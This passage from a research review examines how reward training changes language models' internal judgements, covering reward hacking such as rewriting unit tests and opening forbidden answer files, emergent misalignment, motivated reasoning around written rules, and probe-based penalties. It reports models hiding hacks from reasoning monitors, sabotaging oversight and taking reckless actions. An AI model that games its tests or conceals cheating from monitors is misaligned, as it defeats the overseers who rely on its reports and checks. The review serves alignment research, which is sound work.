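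Wu and Tang's models had only 3 to 4 billion parameters. In Beigi and colleagues' experiments, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached only 0.10 on the combined score and 0.08 on hacking, while one with 14 billion reached 0.78 and 0.65. Wu and Tang's models may have needed less understanding of the evaluator because their cheat was so easy, and a model can cheat this way without reasoning about what its tests miss.

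### Using the score to discount the reward

Wu and Tang's remedy, Advantage Modification, uses the shortcut score to reduce the reward before GRPO calculates the advantage. The more successful of its two versions is

r′ = r · (1 − α·σ(z)) if z > 0, and r′ = r otherwise

Here *r* is the original reward, *z* is how many standard deviations a rollout's shortcut score is above its group's average, and α sets the strength. Suppose half of a group rewrites the tests and *z* is 1 for each of those rollouts. With α = 1, their reward falls from 3.5 to 0.94, which is still more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. With α = 2, it falls to −1.62, so cheating is worse than failing. This probably explains why going from α = 1 to α = 2 cut Phi-4-mini's hack rate from 84.0% to 24.9%. Wu and Tang used α = 2 for their main results:

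| Model | Hack rate, no intervention | Hack rate, discounted reward | Problems solved, no intervention | Problems solved, discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 24.9% | 1.2% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% | 18.1% | 11.5% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | 16.0% | 14.0% | 24.5% |

Wu and Tang measured the share of problems the models solved without access to the tests. Phi-4-mini solved 15.2% when trained without that access, so the remedy recovered most of the lost ability. Some of the remaining hacking may come from comparing each rollout with its own group. If every rollout in a group is a rewrite, those with below-average scores keep their full reward.

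The remedy would work even if the score had no influence on the model, because the score only has to identify the rollouts that cheat. An outside model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, did nearly as well when Wu and Tang used it to penalise rollouts that appeared to exploit the evaluator, with hack rates of 31.6% for Phi-4-mini and 23.6% for Llama-3.2-3B. Wu and Tang also describe reading the score at the last token of the prompt, but all the rollouts in a group share a prompt, so they would all get the same score and none would lose any reward. The score presumably comes from the responses, where it could just be detecting a rewrite that the model has already written.

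### Does the signal drive the cheat, warn of it or label it?

Interventions on other models have had different results. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B coding problems with corrupted tests that it could pass only by cheating. They found a direction in the model's activations that separates moments when it hacks from moments when it declines to. The words most closely associated with the hacking end included "trick" and "disguise". Limiting how far the activations could move toward that end cut the hack rate from 27% to 3% or less, with no significant loss in performance on the original problems.

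The direction separates a decision to cheat from a decision not to, so limiting it may block the decision itself and provide little evidence about any judgement behind it. The result may therefore be weak support for reversal, even though the direction is associated with trickery and drives the cheat. Adding a list of principles against reward hacking to the prompt also cut the hack rate, to 2%. The model could evidently tell what counted as a hack and avoid it, which fits outweighing better than reversal.

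In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026), a stronger reward-hack signal did not always mean more exploitation. Wilhelm and Kao fine-tuned versions of a Qwen model on different mixtures of ordinary and reward-hacking examples, then put them in a text-based household game where they could choose an easy grader or falsely claim to have finished. The version trained only on hacking examples had the highest average signal, 0.97, but exploited the game in only 1.9% of steps. The version trained on an even mixture had a signal of 0.89 and an exploit rate of 45%. The classifier behind the signal had learned to tell the hacking-only version from one trained on ordinary examples, so the signal may partly reflect how a model was trained. Steering against the hacking direction reduced exploitation in some versions, but not consistently.

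Anthropic's findings suggest that the model has an internal warning and overrides it. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internal states indicate awareness at the time that the actions are transgressive. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's analysis of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that strongly amplifying features associated with unsafe behaviour made that behaviour less common. This is apparently because the features represent both the action and its bad associations, and so can trigger a refusal. If the model had been treating the warning as a reason to act, amplifying it should have made the behaviour more common. But strong amplification can push a model outside its normal range, so the features may have a different effect at ordinary levels.

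### Using the truth to choose the falsehood

The clearest case of reversal comes from a simple game in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026). Models received a secret bit, 0 or 1, and an "ally" or a "rival" asked for it. Telling an ally the truth earned 1 point and lying lost 1. Lying to a rival earned 1.5 points and telling the truth lost 2. The letters that stood for 0 and 1 changed on every trial, so a model couldn't succeed by always giving the same letter.

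After reward training, Gemma-2-9B lied to rivals on every trial and told allies the truth almost every time. A model that ignored which answer was true would have given rivals the false one only about half the time, so Gemma must have used its judgement of the truth to pick the false answer.

Llama-3.1-8B showed both disconnection and reversal in the same game. With one step size and batch size, it learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. With different settings, it lied to them every time. A probe could recover the bit perfectly in both cases. The two outcomes fit the toy policy, where a falling readout passes through zero before it reverses, but they don't show that the first model would eventually have learned to lie.

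The bit is a fact stated in the prompt, which is much simpler than a model's judgement of its own work. When models had to infer the bit from a comparison, reinforcement learning failed in all three attempts to teach them to lie to rivals but not to allies.

The game also shows that the usual tests can mislead. A probe trained only on conversations with allies ranked the truth almost perfectly backwards in conversations with rivals, with an AUROC of 0.006, while one trained on both kinds scored 1.000. With allies, the true answer is also the answer the model should give, so the first probe may have learned to predict the answer instead of the truth. A backwards probe therefore doesn't by itself show reversal. Failed steering doesn't by itself show disconnection either. Adding the second probe's direction to Gemma's activations made at most 2 in 1,000 answers truthful at the strengths tested,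 even though the model must have been using the truth.

Reversal can also happen without any reward for being wrong. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) used supervised training to fine-tune the open model OLMo 2 7B on 2,000 correctly labelled examples of news articles written by people or by AI. Laubrock then scored how well the model's answers separated the two kinds of text, where 0 means guessing and a negative score means getting them backwards. On newspaper articles from another source, the model scored 2.18, compared with −0.06 for a version trained without these examples. On chat messages, it scored −0.58, compared with 0.04.

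A probe could still tell human from AI chat messages about as well as before, so the model still contained this information. The model had learned to rely on features that distinguish human from AI news, and in chat messages some of these features indicate the opposite. Researchers who find a reversed readout in a reward-trained model therefore need to check whether the reward opposed the judgement, or whether the model learned to read the judgement correctly in one setting and then misapplied that reading in another.

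## When training changes the judgement itself

The simple claim assumes that reward training leaves a judgement intact and changes only its readout. In the maze study, however, training extended a judgement to something new, because the model came to represent rewarded moves along an axis it already had. Training might also shift a judgement towards whatever earns reward. A model could then represent a cheat as good work, and strengthening the readout of that judgement would make the cheating worse.

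### An estimate of being on the right track

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for a model's internal estimate of whether its current approach will succeed. They built it from a guessing game where a player rewrites paragraphs to fit a hidden rule, such as "include a dash". The player gets only +1 or −1 after each attempt, and after finding the rule, follows it in every new paragraph.

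The team had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 of these games and ran them through Qwen3-8B. From each game, they took the first new paragraph after the player found the rule. They averaged Qwen's activations over the text after the point where the paragraph met the rule, then subtracted the average over the text before that point. In "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it", that point is the dash.

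The resulting direction, the value axis, distinguished the two parts with an AUROC above 0.95 on 25 rules that the team had not used to build it. The axis could partly track position, which weakens this result, because the text after the rule is met also comes later in the paragraph. But position can't explain the effects of steering. Steering Qwen towards high value on competition maths problems made it backtrack less and made it more likely to say that its answer would be correct. Steering towards low value did the opposite. The effect reversed when the team asked whether the answer would be *incorrect*, so the axis doesn't just promote the word "yes". On programming problems, steering towards high value produced shorter code with fewer comments. The axis therefore provides a readout of this judgement and affects whether the model continues with its approach and how much it explains.

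### Training a preference for a word

The team then used DPO to train 50 copies of the model, each to pick a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a list of four or five. They trained ten more to avoid a word. The training objective didn't refer to the value axis, but the axis shifted anyway:

| Share of trials | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| The model picks the preferred word | 27% | 88% |
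| The preferred word has the highest value in the model's answer | 21% | 36.2% |
| The avoided word has the lowest value in the model's answer | 21.9% | 27.3% |

The preferred word ranked highest more often in 44 of the 50 models, and its value also rose in ordinary sentences. The models explained their code less when the team asked them to use the preferred word in function and variable names, and more when they used an avoided word. A variable's name doesn't affect whether code works, so training had given the models unfounded confidence.

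The judgement had moved only a little towards the reward. After training, the models nearly always picked the preferred word, but that word had the highest value in only about a third of trials. The value axis also doesn't seem to drive the choice. The word's value barely changed where it appeared in the user's list, and raising its value there didn't make the original model pick it more often. Steering along a different direction, the "boundary" axis, did raise the selection rate, from 37.7% to 44.1%. Jiang and colleagues built this axis by comparing paragraphs written before and after the player's first +1, and they think it tracks how likely something is to win approval.

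In the toy policy, a judgement gets no gradient from a decision that doesn't use it, so the policy doesn't predict a shift in the value axis. DPO may have changed the boundary axis, and that change may then have shifted the value axis once the model had written the word. The team measured the value axis two layers later than the boundary axis, which fits this explanation, but they didn't test the explanation.

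The model also had no reason to consider "grapefruit" a good or bad choice before training. The experiment shows that training can attach value to something neutral, but not that it can overturn a judgement that something is wrong. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether training a model to misbehave raises the value it assigns to misbehaviour. If it does, a model that learned to rewrite tests should become less likely to stop partway through, because high value suppresses backtracking.

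A rise in value can also be justified. When the team fine-tuned Qwen on one set of maths problems, value rose on unseen problems of the same kind but not on a different maths benchmark. The model had probably become better at that kind of problem, in which case its estimate of success should have risen.

### Which judgements should follow reward

Reward training should change a model's judgement of whether something will succeed, because success depends on the grader. If the grader accepts rewritten tests, an accurate forecast has to change to predict that rewriting them will work. But whether a statement is false or an action is forbidden doesn't depend on the grader, so those judgements don't have to change to stay accurate. The model also uses them for other purposes, and by the earlier argument about outgoing weights, this should keep them stable while reward changes one readout.

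This is a hypothesis, and the evidence for it comes from separate experiments. Beigi and colleagues' coding model first rationalised its hacks as correct but later recognised them as failures, so reward didn't permanently distort its judgement of correctness.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) provide a closer test in *Honesty Is a Race*. They used GRPO to train a small model on logic puzzles that asked whether a conclusion follows from a set of facts and rules. Answering "derivable" without a valid proof always earned some reward, even when the answer was wrong. To earn reward for answering "underivable", the model had to list everything that does follow, and a program checked the list. When the reward for an unproved "derivable" was too high, the model called most underivable conclusions derivable. On the easier puzzles, a probe fitted before this training could still read the true answer from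 the model's activations.

So the judgement survived direct conflict with a policy gradient reward. The reward also favoured valid proofs, which require working out what follows from the facts, and this may have helped preserve the judgement. If the hypothesis is right, the judgement should fade more in a run that doesn't reward proofs, unless something else still uses it.

Ordinary post-training also leaves judgements of truth largely in place. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, trained truth probes on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and applied them to the chat model. These probes came within four percentage points of the accuracy of probes trained on the chat model itself. The refusal direction changed much more. Adding the chat model's refusal direction made the chat model refuse every harmless request in the test, while adding the base model's direction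 made it refuse only 8%. This fits the hypothesis, since post-training targets refusal directly. But post-training usually rewards true statements over false ones, so it put little pressure on the judgement of truth to change.

### When "this is false" gives way

Training can change a model's judgement of truth if it targets the belief itself. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that false facts implanted by training on synthetic documents came to look more like known truths than known falsehoods on standard truth probes.

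In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of teaching Qwen3.6-27B the same false claim. For one dataset, they told a model to answer as if the claim were true and never admit that it was false. For the other, they had it describe a world in which the claim was true, including what followed from it. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning. Both datasets taught Qwen to assert the claim. After training on the descriptions of that world, most models' truth probes ranked the false version above the true one. More of the belief in the true version survived training on the instructed answers.

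A model's other uses of a judgement can keep it from changing only if training leaves those uses alone. Training on a coherent story built around a false fact changes many of them at once, because the model has to rely on that fact to predict many different sentences. Rewarding a single answer is closer to the instructed assertions, since it favours an output without supplying a story in which that output is true.

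Training may change some of the judgement even without a story. In another experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on wrong answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sport. The model's multiple-choice probabilities still favoured the right answers, but a truth probe became worse at distinguishing right answers from the kind of wrong answers the model had learned to give. Using only one of these measures would have misled a researcher about whether the judgement had survived.

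### A change of character

Training a model on bad answers about one topic can also change its behaviour far outside that topic. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about a single subject. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the version trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow task to generally malicious behaviour.

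The team used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's features before and after training. The feature with the strongest control over the effect responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the fine-tuned versions less malicious. Several features for sarcastic characters had similar effects. The team suggests that a model learns to write in the voices of many different characters during pretraining, and that training on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them.

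Reward can produce the same change. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers, and it became broadly misaligned too. A "bad boy" persona appeared in one version's reasoning. A score contains much less information than a dataset of bad answers, so the model probably already had some representation of such a persona.

Reward hacking had a milder effect. A model from the o3-mini family that learned to cheat on about 80% of programming tasks scored 0% on the main misalignment test, as did a GPT-4o fine-tuned on cheating solutions. But both sabotaged oversight more than versions that hadn't learned to cheat, and more often gave confident answers to questions that needed tools they didn't have. The toxic persona feature was also more active in the cheating GPT-4o, though less so than in versions trained on bad advice.

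Training on bad advice also weakens the model's usual character. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) identified a feature that is most active where the assistant's reply begins. Restoring this feature reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned version of the model tested.

The toy policy can represent a change of character with one addition. Let *c* be how far the model has taken on a malicious character, and let the readout on a given topic be

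w = w₀ − k·c

Each topic has its own *w*₀, but all topics share *c*, and *k* is how strongly the character affects the readout. If reward favours answers the model judges bad, training lowers *w*₀ on that topic and raises *c*. With *k* = 2 and equal learning speeds, four-fifths of the change in the readout comes through *c*, so it also affects every other topic. When the readout on the trained topic has fallen from 1 to −1, the others have fallen from 1 to −0.6. With *k* = 0.5, the others fall only to 0.6. Cheating on tests may have a weaker link to a malicious character than dangerous advice does, which would explain its milder effect.

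### Has the judgement changed, or the character?

In this version of the toy policy, the judgement *e* doesn't change. The model still distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones, but its new character prefers the harmful ones. Alternatively, training may have altered the judgement so that the model no longer judges harmful answers to be harmful. The bank robbery answer suggests a change of character, because a model that had merely lost its sense of harm should give harmful advice only occasionally, by accident. The answer isn't conclusive, since a model could imitate a villain's speech without using any judgement of harm.

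Other evidence suggests that a model's judgement of harm can survive a change in its behaviour. Zhao and colleagues found that models kept almost the same internal signal of harm after malicious fine-tuning. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* that models use largely separate parameters to generate harmful content and to recognise it. But neither study measured the judgement of harm in an emergently misaligned model.

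Misaligned models can sometimes describe themselves accurately. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models on wrong trivia answers or insecure code. On a scale where 1 is fully misaligned, the models' average self-rating rose from 0.04 to 0.53, then fell to 0.19 after training on correct examples. This suggests they still had a usable concept of harm. But a model playing a villain might call itself evil without assessing its own behaviour.

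Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) later found, in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, that the change of character isn't always consistent. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data. Models trained on bad medical, financial or extreme sports advice described themselves as similar to a misaligned AI, and usually recognised their harmful answers as their own. Models trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice also gave harmful answers, but described themselves as similar to an aligned AI. The insecure code model picked its own harmful answers over a harmless alternative only 14% of the time. A single variable *c* is therefore too simple, because training can change how a model behaves without a matching change in how it describes itself.

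All six models also rated harmful answers too leniently and harmless ones too harshly. Their judgement of harm may have weakened, but Weckauff and colleagues point out that any noisy rater's scores drift towards the middle of the scale, and their study had no control to rule this out. Character and judgement may also not be fully separable. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that giving a model a persona with a historically different worldview partly shifts its internal representation of truth.

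The false-fact experiments suggest that an intact judgement may even contribute to the change of character. Among the models trained on instructed assertions, the more the truth probe still favoured the true fact, the more misaligned the model became on unrelated questions, with a correlation of 0.96 when one outlier, a fact about Pluto, is left out. The coherent story produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. A model that still represents a statement as false is in effect learning to lie when it learns to assert it, and this could strengthen dishonest characters. If the model comes to believe the statement, there is no lie to learn. (Inoculation prompting, which gives permission for bad behaviour during training, relies on a similar idea.)

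These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't establish that reward training would have the same effect. The way the instructed assertions were written may also have mattered. They came from a model that had been told to hide a falsehood, and they could carry traces of a dishonest writer even with the instructions removed. Models trained on the coherent story were less misaligned even when the same amount of belief in the true fact survived, so surviving belief can't be the whole explanation.

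## Self-restraint and the ways training can get around it

A judgement that survives reward training can keep a model from cheating if the model acts on it. A model shows self-restraint when its own judgement leads it to pass up an action that would earn reward. In the toy policy, this means the shortcut earns reward but *w*·*e* is negative enough that the policy is unlikely to take it.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Self-restraint is only one possible reason for a low rate of cheating. To tell it apart from the others, a researcher can look for what would make the model cheat:

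| Why the model doesn't take the shortcut | What would change that |
|---|---|
| It lacks the skill | Showing it a version that works |
| It expects a penalty | Convincing it that the grader will reward the shortcut |
| It refuses without judging the action harmful | Removing the refusal signal (changing the judgement of harm does nothing) |
| Self-restraint | Changing the judgement, with skill and expected reward held fixed |

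Wu and Tang's models had an honest phase that could be mistaken for restraint, but it ended once the models had a way of rewriting the tests that worked. A model that holds back because it expects a penalty is also acting on a judgement, but one about reward, so it should stop holding back once the penalty ends. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so a model can refuse a request without judging it harmful.

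### Does restraint wear away or protect itself?

Restraint costs reward by definition, so we might expect training to wear it away, as *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* implies.

The opposing argument is that training won't remove a model's restraint. Training can only reinforce what the model tries, so an action it never tries can't earn the reward that would make it more likely. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) studies a deliberate version of this, in which a model changes what it tries during training to influence what it learns. The argument also applies to a model that avoids the action without any plan to influence training.

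The toy policy can show how much protection this gives. Suppose that the shortcut always earns one point more than an honest attempt, and that training changes only the general tendency, *b*. The shortcut's logit then rises at the rate π(1−π). The time it takes to climb from −x to 0, where the policy takes the shortcut half the time, is

time = eˣ − e⁻ˣ + 2x

This takes about 11 units of training from a starting point of −2, where the probability of the shortcut is 12%, and about 1,111 units from −7, where the probability is 0.09%. Strong restraint therefore lasts about a hundred times as long, but training still removes it. A developer who only counted shortcuts would get little warning, because the policy takes the shortcut on fewer than 12% of attempts for 99% of the longer run.

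GRPO shortens the delay because one rewarded shortcut in a group of honest failures gets a large advantage. The climb from −7 takes about 77 times as long as the climb from −2 with groups of eight attempts, but only about 14 times as long with very large groups.

These figures describe average changes, but a real run samples a limited number of attempts. At a logit of −7, 30,000 attempts would include about 27 shortcuts, which training could then reinforce. At −12, there is an 83% chance that they would include none. So strong enough restraint can last a whole run by preventing the shortcuts that training would reinforce.

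An arithmetic experiment with the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B shows that training can reinforce an exploit only if the model produces it during sampling. The grader had a planted bug that made it also accept the wrong answer that comes from treating every minus sign as a plus. The model never found this exploit at first. The experimenter then made the problems longer, printed the wrong answer in the prompt and included an example of copying it. Within about five training steps, the model was copying the wrong answer every time.

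The experimenter next required at least four lines of working but didn't check whether they were right. The model could have written fake working and then copied the wrong answer, but it almost never tried this, and its true accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. This result supports the premise that training can't reinforce what a model doesn't try. It provides little evidence about restraint, because nothing suggests that a judgement held the model back. The result also comes from single runs of one very small model.

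The same effect can protect bad behaviour. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained language models in simple grid-based games and found that the models never tried the safe policy, so training couldn't reinforce it. In one game, the model settled on an unsafe, high-reward shortcut after finding it. Adding a bonus for more varied behaviour didn't solve the problem.

Developers also have reasons to make models try more things. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) notes growing evidence that current reinforcement learning may mostly amplify what the original model can already do, and argues for deliberately seeking out new behaviour. A model that never tries an action can't be rewarded for it, which helps protect the model's restraint. If exploration methods work, they should weaken that protection.

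### Rewarding a model for breaking its rules

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested how well a model's restraint lasts when it reduces the model's reward. They taught OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-20b a constitution, a written set of rules that included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems and penalised it for answering the same requests in plain form.

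This raised the original gpt-oss-20b's rate of harmful answers to new maths-style requests from 8% to 82% in 60 steps, without constitution training. The constitution-trained models reached 60% in the same number of steps and had roughly caught up by 120. Constitution training therefore slowed the change by a factor of about two at most, even though these models started out answering fewer such requests. Leaving the rule against harm out of the constitution made little difference to the delay, so it probably didn't come from a judgement of harm.

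Khursheed and colleagues also trained models in coding environments that rewarded cheating. On coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, the original model's hack rate rose from 3% to 38%, and the constitution-trained models learned to cheat too. But on short text tasks unlike the training environments, the constitution-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model. So some of the effect of constitution training survived outside the setting where it reduced reward.

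The team measured behaviour but not internal states, so the experiment does not show how training overcame the rules. Training could do this in at least four ways.

### A stronger general tendency

The general tendency to take an action can grow until it outweighs the judgement, as it mostly did in the shopping assistants. Training may be able to do this even where the model rarely samples the action, if the model is less restrained elsewhere. Suppose the shortcut's logit starts at −2 on half of the problems and −7 on the other half, and all of them share the same *b*. Reward on the first half raises *b* for both, so the logit on the second half reaches 0 after about 75 units of training instead of 1,111.

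This could explain why the delay was so short in Khursheed and colleagues' experiment. Their training also rewarded helpful answers to borderline requests, which the models were presumably more willing to give. This is conjecture, but it would be easy to test by leaving out the borderline requests and checking whether the delay gets longer.

The team also reminded the trained models of their rules, either by putting the constitution in the prompt or by starting the model's reasoning with a reminder. Neither brought the rate of harmful answers close to its original level. A reminder should make a relevant judgement more active, so either the general tendency had become too strong for the reminder to counteract or the readout had weakened. Researchers could test which happened by steering the judgement of harm before and after training.

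### A line of thought that never triggers the judgement

The toy policy has one fixed judgement for each problem, but a reasoning model can approach the same problem in several ways, some of which may never activate the judgement. Suppose a model cheats 5% of the time when it considers whether its solution is legitimate, and 50% of the time when it thinks only about the score. If it thinks only about the score in 5% of attempts, it cheats in about 7% of attempts overall.

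That line of thought earns more reward, and GRPO reinforces the reasoning along with the answer. Once the model thinks only about the score in 95% of attempts, it cheats in about 48% of them. It has stopped having the thoughts that would lead it to apply its judgement, although the judgement and its readout haven't changed.

In the reasoning that Khursheed and colleagues examined, the original gpt-oss-20b, after training, argued in only 34% of its harmful answers that its rules didn't apply. It often seemed to treat a seriously harmful request as a standard optimisation problem.

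The claim that the judgement was inactive is conjecture, because the model might have registered the harm without writing about it. To check, researchers could track Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness signal while the model reasons. The maths wording might weaken that signal before any reasoning begins, so they would need to compare the same requests before and after training.

### A reinterpretation that makes the action seem acceptable

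A model may also consider its rules and conclude that they allow the action. Khursheed and colleagues found this in 92% of the constitution-trained models' harmful answers. One model reasoned that a shiv, an improvised knife, was "just a small weapon". Another, asked about using stolen credit card details without being caught, called this a "non-lethal crime" and concluded that it did not count as serious harm.

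The team calls this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning towards a conclusion the model is already inclined to reach. They compared constitutions that gave different reasons for the rules, or none, and the models argued their way around the rules about equally often under each one.

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, had earlier observed such reasoning increase during training. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to prefer one kind of answer, such as complying with harmful requests or choosing an immediate payoff over a later one. They then gave it a constitution with instructions to do the opposite. With each round of training, the model followed the constitution less and justified its answers more. In one case, it reasoned that writing a racist essay would be good for society because the resulting anger would raise awareness of racism.

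A larger language model rated how motivated the reasoning was, and its scores were within one point of a human's on a five-point scale in 46 of 50 cases. The training used KTO, a method that learns from answers labelled good or bad, so the results aren't evidence about policy gradients. They do show that motivated reasoning isn't specific to harm, since models trained to take risks found reasons to do so under a constitution with instructions to be cautious, and models trained to be cautious did the reverse.

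A model can even reinterpret a rule as a reason to break it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes a model that identified certain tricks as reward hacks but framed its own use of them as preventing reward hacking. In the same study, prohibiting hacks delayed and reduced them across four models but didn't prevent them.

The model may act for reasons other than its written argument. If "just a small weapon" makes its internal judgement of harm less negative, the reinterpretation has got around that judgement. If the judgement stays the same, the model may already have been going to answer, and the argument rationalises something else, such as a stronger general tendency. Howe and Carroll's experiment fits the second possibility better, because the constitution appeared only after training had established the preference. Researchers could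 test this by measuring the judgement just before and after the argument, then deleting the argument to see whether the model still answers.

Reinterpretation can also be temporary. Beigi and colleagues' coding model kept hacking after it stopped defending its hacks as valid.

### Silence about the judgement

Training can also stop a model from writing down a judgement that it still has. When Google released Gemini 4 Argon, it reported an accidental case in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to the model's written reasoning during a training run (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The run was small and not part of any production model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

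During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the grader, the terms stayed about as frequent. The penalty therefore seems to have made the model mention its hacking less.

If the signs of hacking in the solutions give a fair count of the hacks, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common, while openly discussed ones fell by only about 10%. The larger figure of 61% is for terms, not hacks. The model seems mostly to have learned to write less about hacking.

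In the terms used here, the penalty weakened the judgement's readout to the model's written reasoning. This makes the judgement harder to detect for anyone who monitors the reasoning. It weakens the judgement's restraint on the model only if writing "this is a cheat" makes a model less likely to go through with it, which is conjecture. There is some reason to doubt it, because Khursheed and colleagues put reminders of the rules into the model's reasoning and this didn't restore its refusals. But a reminder of the rules is different from a statement that the current action breaks them. A more direct test would be to insert that statement into the model's reasoning in cases where it hacks without mentioning it, and see whether it stops.

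*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* found that models often left hacks out of their reasoning, or disguised them, even though training neither penalised disclosure nor rewarded concealment. This happened about 30% of the time in two Qwen models and nearly always in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Some of these models may never have recognised that they were cheating, in which case they had no judgement to leave out.

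Teaching a model not to cheat may make the remaining cheating harder to find. Khursheed and colleagues summarise an experiment in which Colognese and Ward (2026) trained models to oppose cheating, then rewarded them for hacking. The models that learned to hack anyway produced more motivated reasoning and left more hacks unmentioned. In Khursheed and colleagues' own experiment, language models that monitored difficult software tasks caught a smaller share of hacks by constitution-trained models than by the original model. The constitution-trained models seemed to cheat on tasks where cheating was harder to spot.

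## Bringing reward into line with the model's judgement

Khursheed and colleagues taught a model rules and then rewarded it for breaking them. The rules mostly just slowed the change. If the correlation between judgement and reward determines what happens to a readout, a developer should do better by changing that correlation than by teaching rules. They could add the judgement to the reward, change what the rewarded action means to the model, train the readout directly, or confine the unwanted learning to one part of the network and then delete that part.

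### Adding the judgement to the reward

In the toy policy, suppose the developer adds λ·e to the reward for taking the shortcut, so a shortcut that the policy judges to be a cheat earns less. The reward gap becomes Δ + λe, and

change in w ∝ E[π(1−π)·Δ·e] + λ·E[π(1−π)·e²]

The new term can't be negative, because e² can't be. If the reward opposes the judgement in proportion to its strength, so that Δ = −c·e, the readout stops falling when λ reaches c and grows when λ exceeds c.

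Fel and colleagues tried this on Qwen3.5-9B with a version of Countdown. The prompt gave only a range containing the target number and told the model not to read a separate file that held the exact target. A correct answer earned 1 point on the first attempt and slightly less on later ones, while failure earned nothing. Under ordinary GRPO, the share of rollouts that opened the forbidden file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solving fell to zero.

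The team then subtracted an internal score from the reward. In one version, the score came from a probe trained to tell forbidden file reads from permitted ones. In another, it came from the average difference in activations between honest and cheating solutions to general software tasks. With these scores, peeking nearly disappeared within about ten updates, and honest solving reached 0.96–0.98. A score based on a random direction didn't help, so the improvement depended on what the score measured.

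The size of the penalty helps to explain the speed. The team standardised the scores within each group of 32 rollouts and multiplied them by up to 0.4. If the score separates peeking from other rollouts perfectly and 15% of rollouts peek, the penalty for peeking is about 1.12 points, which is more than the one-point difference between success and failure. If half of the rollouts peek, the penalty falls to 0.8 points. So the penalty could make peeking less rewarding than an honest failure at the start of training, but might not have done so once peeking was common.

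Honest solving was also easier than it sounds, because the target was always the lowest number in the range. The model could earn full reward by learning this pattern, and no instruction prohibited doing so.

The effect carried over to chess puzzles, which none of the models had trained on. Each puzzle came with a forbidden file containing the best move. The original model peeked at the file in 30% of puzzles and solved 26% honestly. After ordinary GRPO on Countdown, it peeked in 99% and solved 1% honestly. The models trained with an internal score peeked in at most 0.4% and solved 48–71% honestly.

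These results fit the correlation account, because making the forbidden action less rewarding reversed the behaviour. But they don't show that the model came to rely more on its own judgement. It may have become less inclined to open extra files however it judged them, which corresponds to a fall in *b* in the toy policy. The score also didn't have to come from the model being trained. Scores from a frozen reference model, Qwen3.6-35B, worked as well in Countdown and gave the best result in chess. Similarly, an outside model nearly matched the internal score in Wu and Tang's discounted reward. One drawback is that training on a probe can make the probe less reliable.

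*Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of interventions against reward hacking, shows how errors in the penalty affect hacking. It trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems that the model could pass by overwriting the function that ran the tests. Without any intervention, the trained model hacked 79% of the time. A penalty based on a probe of the model's activations reduced this to 0%, although the probe classified only 80% of attempts correctly during training. A monitor with random errors added, so that it was right 90% of the time, left an average hacking rate of 15%.

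That average came mainly from one run in which the model still had an incentive to hack. A hack earned 3.5 points if the monitor missed it and 0.5 if the monitor caught it. The monitor caught nine hacks in ten, so a hack earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points on average, while an ordinary failure earned 0.5. That catch rate wasn't high enough to make failing honestly the better option, as the toy policy would predict. The paper suggests that the probe did better because it also responded to early signs of hacking.

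### Changing what the action means

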